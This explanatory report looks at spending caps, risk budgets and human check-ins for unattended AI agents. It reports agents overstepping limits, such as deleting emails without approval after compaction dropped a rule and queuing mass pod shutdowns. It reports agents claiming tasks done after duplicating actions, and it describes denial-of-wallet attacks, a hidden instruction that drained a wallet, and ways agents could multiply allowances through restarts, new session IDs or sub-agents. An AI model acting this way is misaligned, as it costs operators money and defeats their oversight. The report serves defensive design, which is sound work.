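These results suggest that a cumulative risk budget can improve safety without ruining an agent's usefulness, but they don't show how much keeping a running total helps. When Pan and colleagues removed the shared budget, the average success rate of malicious user requests rose from 45% to about 86%. For Llama 3 70B, attacks then succeeded exactly as often as with no defence, so the comparison seems to be between a budget and no defence. A comparison with a fixed limit on each step would have shown whether the accumulation matters.

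They also chose the budget of 20 after trying seven values, from 5 to 10,000, on the same models and type of attack. A company with different tasks would need to find its own budget and might not get such good results.

The risk points come partly from rules. TAS starts with a value between 0.5 and 12 based on words in the tool's name and inputs. It multiplies this by 0.8 if the action only reads data, 1.8 if it sends something over a network and 2.2 if it is irreversible. Outside recipients and personal data also increase the score. A simple search uses 0.4 points, while a tool called "send_email" that writes to an outside address uses at least 38.9, nearly twice the entire budget. A second score, from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, then adjusts the figure.

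A tool's name can affect its starting score more than what the tool does. A tool called "send_payment" contains two of the danger words that Pan and colleagues list, so it starts at 12 points. One called "issue_refund" contains none, so it would probably start at 2, though both may move the same amount of money. The rules also don't include the amount, so only the second score could differ between a $5 payment and a $5,000 one.

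They altered 10% of the scores at random to test how much scoring errors matter. The attack success rate rose by only half a percentage point, but success at ordinary tasks fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples, but sampling doesn't correct a rule that scores every refund too low, because the error is the same each time.

The paper also reports that TAS wrongly flags 36.68% of harmless cases on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. That figure is exactly the share of tasks the agent failed to complete. An agent with no defence scores 43.26% on the same measure, even though it cannot flag anything. It is therefore unclear how often the budget itself stops legitimate work.

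A dollar cap limits what the agent pays out, while a budget of 20 risk points limits only a sum of estimates. In these tests, almost half of the direct attacks still succeeded under the risk budget. Risk scores are worth using for harms that have no price, but a company shouldn't combine them with its dollar count, because it would then lose its only guarantee, the limit on what the agent pays out.

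### What the running total should include

Even when every action has a dollar value, designers have to choose what to add up. Gross exposure is the value of everything the agent has paid out, and it never falls. Net exposure subtracts money that has come back. If the refund agent pays out $4,000 and the bank returns $1,500, gross exposure is $4,000 and net exposure is $2,500. Under a $5,000 cap, the agent has $1,000 left by the gross measure and $2,500 by the net one.

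A net cap suits work that involves many legitimate reversals, such as booking and cancelling hotel rooms, but it doesn't limit repetition. An agent stuck in a loop could issue a $200 refund, cancel it and start again without its net exposure ever passing $200. If each round costs $2 in bank fees, 10,000 rounds cost $20,000. The net total should fall only when the bank confirms that the money is back, because a cancellation request may fail.

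Knight Capital's losses show how misleading a net figure can be. The firm's mistaken purchases minus its mistaken sales came to about $350 million, which is less than it lost. The purchases and sales were in different companies' shares, whose prices didn't move together. The gross figure was far larger than the loss, but it at least indicated that a large loss was possible.

A company can also count value that the agent has committed but nobody has yet verified. In Popov's example, an agent with a budget of $200,000 starts spending $1,000 an hour on an untried combination of television and retail advertising. The first sales results good enough to judge the change arrive after 48 hours. By then the agent has committed $48,000 to a decision that nobody has assessed, although it is well within its budget. Those results are only an estimate and won't settle whether the whole $48,000 was well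 spent.

Popov proposes a separate limit on spending under an untested change, for example $12,000. At $1,000 an hour, the agent reaches it after 12 hours and then waits another 36 for the results. If verification takes d hours and the limit on unverified spending is U, the agent can spend at most U/d an hour on average, which is $250 for a $12,000 limit and a 48-hour delay. To keep spending $1,000 an hour, the brand has to accept $48,000 of unverified spending or get its results sooner.

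Popov also requires the parties to agree beforehand on what evidence will count, and the agent's confidence in its own decision doesn't qualify. The agent pauses if the evidence is late, and it can't restart the count by moving the money to another channel or handing the work to a second agent. The figures are illustrative, and he doesn't report a campaign that has used such a limit.

On the refund weekend, nobody verifies anything until Monday. With a $5,000 limit on unverified refunds, the misreading agent would stop after 33 refunds of $150, just as it would under a session cap. Unlike a session cap, this limit makes room for new refunds when the supervisor returns and finds earlier ones correct, because those leave the total while the wrong ones stay. A rolling 24-hour cap would have restored the same allowance on Saturday evening without anyone checking the refunds.

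The same method works for actions without a price. The retailer could let the agent send 40 unreviewed emails, then hold the rest until a staff member has read those 40.

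## Whether caps hold when agents run fast, in parallel or through other agents

The proof that a session's exposure stays below its cap assumes that the enforcement point can track the current total and identify which session each action belongs to. It may be unable to do either in a busy system, where an agent can send twenty requests at once, restart halfway through a job or divide the work among ten helpers.

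Most measurements of whether caps hold when agents run fast, in parallel or through other agents come from compute budgets, and very few come from caps on the value of actions. Much of the evidence carries over, because both kinds of cap compare a running total with a ceiling. A counter that misses simultaneous model calls will miss simultaneous refunds for the same reason. The dollar amounts don't carry over, since most of the experiments involved cents. The difficulty of estimating prices doesn't either, because the exact cost of a model call is unknown until the output is complete, whereas the amount of a refund is known when it is requested.

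### Overruns in open-source projects

Khan's catalogue of budget overruns, published in June 2026, draws on the public issue trackers of 21 agent-software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Khan searched the trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. In 63 of the 110, users described an actual overrun. In most of the other 47, someone asked for a spending limit or a developer acknowledged that one was missing or broken.

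The catalogue came from a search for reports of trouble, so it shows that overruns recur across projects but not how common they are. As a partial check, Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without the budget keywords and found relevant reports in 12, though only one person classified those reports.

The main catalogue sorts all 110 reports into eight types.

| Type of failure | Reports |
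|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the software hides or miscounts | 22 |
| Prompts that keep growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Work spread across sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the bill | 6 |

A second person sorted the same reports and agreed only moderately with the first (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many overruns have more than one cause, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

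One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of hearing about it, but Khan found no case of anyone stopping an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly a result of the method, because people rarely report overruns that didn't happen.

Khan then tested five existing tools with a two-cent cap on an agent stuck in a retry loop. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three limit the number of steps, which limits spending only if someone knows what a step will cost. The other two track spending but count the cost of each call only after it returns, so they allow one call too many. Khan's own program, which sets aside an estimated cost before each call, never exceeded the cap.

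Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one test. Another 160 runs of Khan's program, most with randomness on, also produced no overrun. With a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well, so the program's sophistication wasn't the reason.

Nobody has yet shown that the program reduces incidents in ordinary use. Khan connected it to one existing agent framework, Rig, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a five-cent cap. The program allowed the first 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18. It left almost a fifth of the budget unused because its estimates were about 5.6 times the actual cost of a call. At the same average cost, the unused money would have covered five more tasks.

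The cap also depends on accurate usage figures. In a simulation where the model provider reported only half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Checking the total against the real bill after every three calls cut the average overshoot to 23%. A refund cap has the same weakness if the payment system that supplies its amounts leaves out fees.

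### An attack that runs up the bill

Attackers can also cause overruns deliberately. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study an attack called denial of wallet, in which the attacker controls an online tool the agent already has permission to use. The tool returns plausible answers padded with extra text and suggests another query. The harness usually resends the earlier conversation to the model with every call, so the victim keeps paying for each padded answer.

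If the first prompt contains P tokens and each answer adds T more, then N calls process

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 tokens.

With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty calls process 210,000. Doubling the calls nearly quadruples the tokens processed, even though every answer is the same size.

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six families of models, including attacks and normal sessions for comparison. In the worst session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first prompt contained. The bills were still small. Among the 69 attacks whose price they could calculate, the most expensive cost $3.40 and 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive normal session cost $0.025.

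They tested four limits, each at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The harness applies the limits before it sends anything back to the model.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| Prompt growth between turns | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first prompt | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times |
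| Tool-using turns in a row / calls per turn / calls in total | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Session cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against each setting. In all 123 replays, one of the limits stopped the attack from continuing. This is good evidence for the four limits together but weak evidence for a spending cap alone. In a later check on the same recordings, the growth limit acted first in 40 attacks and the token limit in the other one, so the dollar limit never had to act. In live sessions, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider's own size limit acted first in the other two.

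The dollar limit adds up the cost after each call and blocks the next one once the total has passed $0.10, but the provider still charges for the call that passed the limit. In tests designed to get past the growth limit, the cost reached $0.105. A $5,000 refund cap that worked the same way could be exceeded by up to $200, even with refunds going out one at a time. Checking the amount of each refund before sending it prevents this overshoot.

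SC Media reports a similar demonstration by the security firm Forcepoint. A research agent without limits followed a planted source's growing list of related topics, made 500 tool calls and ran up a bill of $10. An agent with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off made one call, for $0.02. The $10 is the product of two numbers Forcepoint chose, the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of $0.02 per call. The tool was simulated, and the firm had not seen this attack in the real world. The demonstration therefore shows how the attack works but is not evidence of likely losses.

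### The cost to legitimate tasks

The limits that stopped the attacks also stopped ordinary work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the moderate limit on tool use interrupted all 60 runs of 8-to-12-step tasks at the sixth turn. They removed these interruptions by applying the limit on consecutive turns only when the prompt was also growing suspiciously, but the unchanged $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven of the 60 runs.

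A further test used a cost limit that rose from $0.10 to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the harness confirmed that the agent had reached particular milestones. Claims of progress by the model or its tools didn't count. On 24 tasks with the model Mistral Small 4, the rising limit allowed 22 successes and interrupted no task before it was complete. A fixed $0.10 limit allowed 13 successes and interrupted nine tasks. The average cost per task was $0.113 with the rising limit and $0.099 with the fixed one.

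The test doesn't show how much the milestones helped, because the rising limit also allowed more spending. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have let just as many tasks finish, but it would have given an attacker the full $0.16 from the start. Raising a limit at milestones is still useful for capping action value. For example, a retailer could start its refund agent with a small allowance and release more as the warehouse confirms that returned parcels have arrived.

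### Simultaneous requests

An agent that works one step at a time can overshoot a cap by at most one action. The overshoot can be much larger when actions run in parallel.

Suppose the retailer's enforcement point checks only whether the recorded total is below $5,000, and adds each refund to the total after the payment service confirms it. The total is $4,900 when the agent sends twenty $200 requests at the same moment. Every check reads $4,900, so every request passes. The retailer pays out another $4,000, which brings the total to $8,900.

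Including the proposed refund in the check helps less than one might expect. At $4,900 the enforcement point would now refuse all twenty requests, since each would take the total to $5,100. But at $4,800 each request fits on its own. All twenty would pass, and the total would reach $8,800. In general, n simultaneous actions worth up to L each can push the total under a cap of B as high as

B + (n − 1) × L.

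A company that can't fix the race condition can still limit how far the agent exceeds the cap by lowering the per-action limit or the number of actions the agent may have in progress.

Current products have this lag. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the documentation for a gateway that passes requests to AI models, describes the gateway's limits as "eventually consistent". The gateway records the cost of a request after it completes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. LiteLLM, another such gateway, also adds the cost of each successful call afterwards and checks the total before the next one. The sample error message in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* shows $5.0032 spent against a cap of $5.00.

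A third of a cent doesn't matter, and companies can reasonably accept this design for model calls that cost a few cents each. Using it for refunds or trades would be a mistake, because a single burst could cost thousands of dollars.

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each model call cost 23 units, so the budget covered only two calls. The sub-agents checked the budget before calling the model and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three checks passed and the sub-agents spent 69 units. The code looks correct when read from top to bottom, which may be why developers keep making this mistake.

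Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time use the budget, and had each sub-agent reserve 31 units before its call. None of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. Only one sub-agent ran in each trial, because two reservations would have needed 62 units. Two calls would have used only 46 units, so the cautious estimate blocked a call that the budget could have covered. This problem mostly disappears with refunds, because the reservation can equal the amount in the request.

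### Reserving the money first

The cap rule's reservations prevent this race condition if the enforcement point checks the total and reserves the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. If the retailer's total is $4,000 when the twenty $200 requests arrive, the enforcement point allows five and refuses the other fifteen.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs. Its plain check can reject an action that is too large for the remaining budget, but doesn't set aside any budget for the actions it allows. The system can also make reservations, which set aside the most an action could use and are stored so that they survive a crash.

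Agent libOS applies this to resources such as tool calls, data transferred and computing time. Its counters for model calls don't measure spending, partly because several attempts to reach the provider can count as one call. A company using the design to cap refunds would have to add dollars as a resource.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

A request that receives no reply is the hardest case for any running total. Agent libOS releases the reservation only if it can establish that the action never started. If the action may have started and there is no better measurement, the system counts the maximum against the cap. It doesn't treat a timeout or a crash as evidence that nothing happened, and it doesn't automatically repeat the action when it restarts. If the outside service can supply a receipt, the system can use it to determine what happened.

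This caution can make the total too high. If the payment service stops responding while the agent sends 25 refunds of $200, the agent reaches its $5,000 cap even if no customer has received any money.

The opposite rule, treating each timeout as a failed payment and no longer counting the money against the cap, would be much more dangerous. Duplicate payments most often happen when a service pays the refunds but its replies are lost. Under this rule, the agent could then keep retrying while its recorded total stayed at zero, and the cap would not stop it.

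A crash can also leave an action uncounted. Agent libOS may record that an action took place and then fail before it updates the budget. The reservation remains in storage, so the recovery process can finish the accounting. A crash would erase a counter held only in the program's memory.

### Who decides when a session starts

Even a total that counts simultaneous requests correctly can't limit an agent that can start a new total. LiteLLM has the same gap as AWS's session rules, because the calling software supplies the session identifier. An administrator can make the gateway reject calls without an identifier, but the caller can still send a different one each time.

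LiteLLM's session counters also expire after an hour by default, so a session that lasts all weekend can get a new allowance without anybody approving it. An administrator who knows about this default can lengthen the period.

A company using Cloudflare can divide a budget by giving a separate allowance to each value of a label that its software attaches to requests, such as the agent's name. An agent that controls the label could then get another allowance by changing its name. The company can set a stronger limit if people have to log in through Cloudflare's access service, because the gateway itself then attaches the user's identity to requests. All of that user's agents can then share one allowance, however many sessions they open.

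Restarts can have the same effect as new identifiers. Suppose the retailer has software that restarts the refund agent whenever it stops working, and that treats a spent cap as a crash. If each restart sets the total back to zero, ten restarts give the agent eleven allowances, worth $55,000, even though the restart software and the cap are both working as intended.

To prevent this, the retailer has to store the total outside the agent's program and attach it to something that outlasts the program, such as the supervisor's grant of authority or the account that pays the refunds. The cap also has to cover copies of the agent. When Agent libOS starts a copy from a saved state, it reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's budget, so starting ten copies of an agent saved with $5,000 left doesn't create $50,000 in spending authority.

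### Sub-agents and shared totals

The refund agent could also multiply its allowance by delegating. If it starts ten sub-agents and each receives its own $5,000 cap, together they can pay out $50,000.

One solution is to divide the original allowance, giving each of the ten sub-agents $500. They then don't have to consult a common total, and together they can't exceed $5,000. But a sub-agent with few customers leaves part of its share unused while a busy one runs out. In an extreme case from Khan's experiment, splitting 60 units equally among three sub-agents gave each 20, less than the 31 that a call had to reserve, so none of them could do anything. Raising the budget to 100 units gave each sub-agent 33, and all three finished within the cap.

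The other solution is to charge each action to the agent that takes it and every agent above it. Zhang's system does this with all the resources it counts. For a money cap, the enforcement point would keep a separate total and cap for every agent, and apply the cap rule to the acting agent and each of its ancestors. It has to reserve the amount under all of these caps together. Otherwise, two sub-agents could race each other for the last of their parent's allowance.

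Suppose the lead agent has a cap of $5,000 and each of its ten sub-agents has a cap of $1,000. The sub-agents' caps add up to $10,000, but together they can't pay out more than $5,000, because every refund also counts against the lead agent's cap. If all ten misread the returns page and each issue 20 wrong refunds of $150 an hour, they reach the shared cap in about ten minutes. If only one goes wrong, its own cap stops it at $1,000, which leaves $4,000 for the others.

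The individual caps matter because a shared total favours whichever sub-agent spends first. In Khan's test with Rig, four sub-agents shared a five-cent budget and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. They stayed within the budget, spending four cents in total, but nothing ensured that the most useful work got the money. Without a cap of its own, a faulty sub-agent could use the whole allowance before the others started.

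Charging every ancestor is harder when sub-agents run on different computers, because every check has to use the same totals. If each computer keeps its own copy and updates the others later, the race condition returns. Khan's code works only inside a single running program. Khan sketches a shared reservation service for larger systems but hasn't built it.

The method also depends on knowing which agent started which. An agent that can open an account with an outside service may be able to start another agent there that isn't linked to the first agent's budget. The enforcement point should therefore block any action whose chain of authority it can't trace. If the retailer's agent hires another company's agent, the cap covers the fee but not what the hired agent does with its own company's money.

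### Who can raise the cap

This accounting doesn't limit an agent that can change its own cap. A company has to prevent the agent from changing the cap or getting around it by other means, such as editing the price list, changing the session identifier or creating another wallet. The agent must also be unable to approve such changes on a person's behalf.

Khan's program prevents an agent's code from copying a budget or spending it twice, but any code with permission to create budgets can make a new one. Khan recommends limiting that permission to a short, named list of files that people can review. The protection then depends on how well that list is controlled.

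Zhang and colleagues propose that when several people set limits on a system, the tightest one applies. Somebody with less authority may tighten a limit set above them but not loosen it. If the company sets a $5,000 cap, the supervisor could reduce it to $3,000 for a quiet weekend but could not raise it to $8,000. Neither she nor the agent could remove the company's cap by adding a more generous one.

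Payment wallets for agents apply this requirement to real money. Circle rejects transfers that would take an agent's wallet past its limit, which is 100 USDC (about $100) a month by default. *I-HITL* (2026) examines how an agent that manages a wallet could bypass the human approval meant to protect its spending limits.

Two incidents show how much money agents can lose. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an attacker widened the permissions of a wallet belonging to Grok, an AI model, then had Grok pass a hidden instruction to a payment bot, which sent out about $150,000 in digital tokens. In the other incident, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent its entire holding of one token, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate.

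A low cap could have blocked both transfers if it covered the tokens involved and, in the first case, if the attacker couldn't loosen it. Circle's transfer limits, for example, cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, so a wallet that holds other valuable tokens needs a limit on those too.

Under the paper's proposal, an agent's operator registers a promise that includes a spending cap and a list of permitted recipients. An insurer could then compare the record of a payment with the promise, without working out how somebody persuaded the agent to pay. Changing the cap requires registering a new promise, so an operator couldn't quietly raise it after a loss. The registered promise makes it easier to decide who should pay for the damage, but the enforcement point still has to stop a payment that breaks it.

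A signed permission can create a similar problem after it leaves the wallet, because its holder may be able to use it in ways the signer didn't expect. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) argues that wallets should check what a permission allows others to do, not only the details it displays. Its proof requires the permission to restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. If a retailer signed a permission for payments of up to $200 but set no total, the holder could collect $200 repeatedly. If the permission also had no time limit, the holder could continue after the agent's session ended.

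## Whether risk grows with unattended time, and what a human check restores

A time limit on an agent's authority could be justified because the agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs, or because a failure does more harm when nobody is there to stop it. As the earlier weekend calculation showed, the second reason can justify a time limit even if the first does not hold.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in every hour, however long it has been running. The chance that it has failed at least once after n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% after 10 hours and 38% after 48. A supervisor who returns after 48 hours is therefore four times as likely to find a failure as one who returns after 10, even though the hourly risk is constant. If there is a failure, it will also have been running for about 26 hours on average, compared with five.

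Deterioration matters because it changes what a check-in has to do. If the failure rate is constant, a check-in that finds nothing wrong leaves the next hour as risky as the last, so check-ins help only by ending failures that have already begun. If the agent gets worse as it runs, the check-in also has to remove the cause of the decline. Otherwise, the system returns full permissions to an agent that is less reliable than when it last had them.

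### Success rates on longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on software tasks and records how often agents complete the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. METR had too little data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%, which matter most to a company that leaves an agent unattended.

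These horizons measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and cautions that this is how long the work would take a person.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured about a quarter (an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59). The predicted horizon for 99% success is a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

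Ord later changed his mind, concluding in February 2026 that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, an agent that has worked for hours is safer than one that has just started, and trust decay puts the tighter limits on the safer agent.

Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show this, because they combine easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, and neither rate changes. In the first hour, 10.5% of runs fail. By the eleventh hour, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so only about 3% of the remaining runs fail in that hour, even though no run has become safer.

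Repeated runs of the same task can avoid this problem. If the failure rate is constant, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, success at the two-hour task is less likely, because its second hour is riskier than a fresh first hour. Zhao estimates how many times longer a task must be for one success to be as likely as two successes at the original length. A factor above two suggests a falling failure rate, and a factor below two suggests a rising one.

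Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. In the older release, the estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for five strong models and pointed to a rising rate for three. But when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured by METR, the result disappeared for all ten strong models.

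Even a clear result could mean either that the agent becomes less reliable as it works or that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for it. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because METR doesn't test the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint whose method depends on assumptions the data can't verify. It gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall, but only weak evidence that they rise.

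Failing a task is also different from causing harm. An agent that gives up on a coding problem counts as a failure in METR's data but may have done no harm.

### Goal drift

Studies of goal drift test whether an agent keeps to its original goal, which is closer to the worry behind trust decay. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions.

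The agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, some of which had 64 steps of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest tests, however, it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it should have.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the drift came from the length of the history or from its contents. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Agents therefore seem to copy the pattern of their past behaviour, and this seems to matter more than the distance from the original instruction. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most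 of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist drift better, but they can still pick it up from the transcript of a model that drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a similar simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even when messages pushed them towards a competing goal. They then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal. They ran each condition ten times.

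Mistakes can reinforce themselves in a similar way. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which errors made later errors more likely in models that don't reason before answering. In the same experiments, when the model Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable to the hundredth turn.

### Rules lost from long sessions

The clearest evidence that long sessions become riskier comes from agents losing track of rules they were given. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. When a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without it.

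In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaned up an inbox under an instruction to get approval before deleting emails. The harness compacted the conversation once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. Across 100 sessions, the agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction, but it made them in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the approval rule. When the user repeated the rule in the next message, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13.

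Other work suggests that the missing rule matters more than compaction itself. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports no loss of control when the compacted text kept the agent's limits, and rates of up to 87% when it left them out. *Governance Decay* (2026) measures the same problem across seven model families and four compaction methods. It describes agents that reliably refuse an action until compaction removes the policy against it.

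Agents lose more of their rules as a session continues. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents started with three rules. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents' task scores barely changed, so a company that checks only whether the work gets done might not notice the missing rules.

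Compaction depends on how much text the agent handles, not on how long it runs. Suppose each refund adds 500 tokens to the agent's context. At 20 refunds an hour, the agent reaches 100,000 tokens after ten hours; at one refund every two seconds, it does so in less than seven minutes. A time-based limit would treat both agents the same. The system could instead narrow permissions after each compaction, as it might after other risky events. Better still, the enforcement point could apply the rule, since no summary can remove it from there.

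The effects in these studies came from what the transcript contained, how many steps the agent had taken and how often the harness had compacted the conversation. None of the studies shows that elapsed time has an effect of its own. An agent that waits ten hours overnight for one email may add almost nothing to its context. Time matters when the agent's circumstances change, as when somebody edits the returns page, but such a change can happen five minutes after a check-in.

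### Failures that last only minutes

A schedule that first removes permissions two hours after a check-in would not stop a short failure that starts soon after the check-in. The cleanup agent's deletions took 90 seconds, and Knight Capital's trading failure lasted 45 minutes.

Trust decay leaves fewer hours in which a fast failure could start, although it can't interrupt one that lasts only 90 seconds. Under the earlier step schedule, the refund agent can pay customers only during its first two unattended hours. If the chance of a fault is a constant 1% an hour, the chance that one begins in those two hours is about 2%, compared with 47% over the 63-hour weekend.

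One near miss might fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long-running session in which the company's coding agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units some computing clusters use to run software. The agent also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated check of each command flagged the danger before anything ran. Trust decay would have blocked the deletions only if the agent's permission to make them had already lapsed, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the session had been running.

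Failures may also be most likely at the start. An agent that misunderstands its instructions, as in the DN42 case, is dangerous from its first action, when it has the most freedom under trust decay.

### How long agents run and how people watch them

Anthropic has measured the length of Claude Code's turns, each of which lasts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly, so a two-hour limit would have affected fewer than one turn in a thousand.

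These figures cover only sessions in which a user gives instructions interactively, and they predate a change that makes longer runs easier. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier labels each action safe or risky and decides whether it may run, so the user doesn't have to approve it. Nuro, a customer Anthropic describes, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and deliver results by morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when he needs to.

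New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in, but acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

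People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions all require somebody at the screen. The data also comes mostly from software development, where people can test the agent's work before they use it, whereas a wrong refund has usually reached the customer before anyone reviews it.

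### Approval fatigue

Check-ins restore little safety if people approve without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are probably safe and should be approved.

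An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that reviewers' attention wears out. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't change with the length of the session.

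Anthropic published the experiment to support its replacement for permission prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people guarding their own systems might take more care. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, so some of the decline could reflect differences between testers.

A supervisor's approval is therefore weak evidence that an agent is working properly. An agent with a 1% hourly failure rate has a 9.6% chance of having failed after ten hours. Suppose the supervisor catches failures at the same rate as the testers, 13.6%, and never raises a false alarm. If she approves the agent, the chance that it has failed drops only to 8.4%. If she caught 80% of failures, her approval would lower it to 2.1%. A system that records only that she approved would restore the same authority to the agent in both cases.

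### What should count as renewal

The easiest rule for users is one that restarts the clock whenever they do anything. But activity shows only that someone is present, not that they have checked anything. In the inbox experiment, the user's first message after compaction was a short phrase such as "continue". An activity rule would have counted that message as a check-in and renewed the agent's permissions just before the agent started deleting emails.

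Explicit approval is a better way to renew an agent's authority because it requires a deliberate act by a known person. A stray message can't renew it, and there is a record of who approved. But frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, and the record looks the same whether or not the person read what they approved.

Another option is to have the person review a summary of the work before renewing. People seem to engage more with a description than with a request to run one command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. A review of finished work may also get less attention than a plan reviewed beforehand.

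The agent shouldn't write this summary. Li's tests showed that agents often report a task as completed after duplicating an action. The enforcement point can write the summary from its own records instead. At 6 a.m. on Saturday, it could show the supervisor that the agent had issued 240 refunds worth $36,000 since her last check-in, next to the total for an ordinary Friday night.

It could also pick five refunds at random for her to read in full. If half the refunds are wrong, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong refund. If one in twenty is wrong, the chance falls to 23%, so she would need a larger sample to find a rarer fault.

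The check-in also has to repair the session, which pressing "approve" does not do automatically. If compaction has removed a rule, the supervisor or the harness should restate it, although in the inbox experiment the agent still broke the rule in 13% of sessions after a reminder. If the transcript is full of wrong refunds, a new session is safer, because the agent might otherwise keep copying them.

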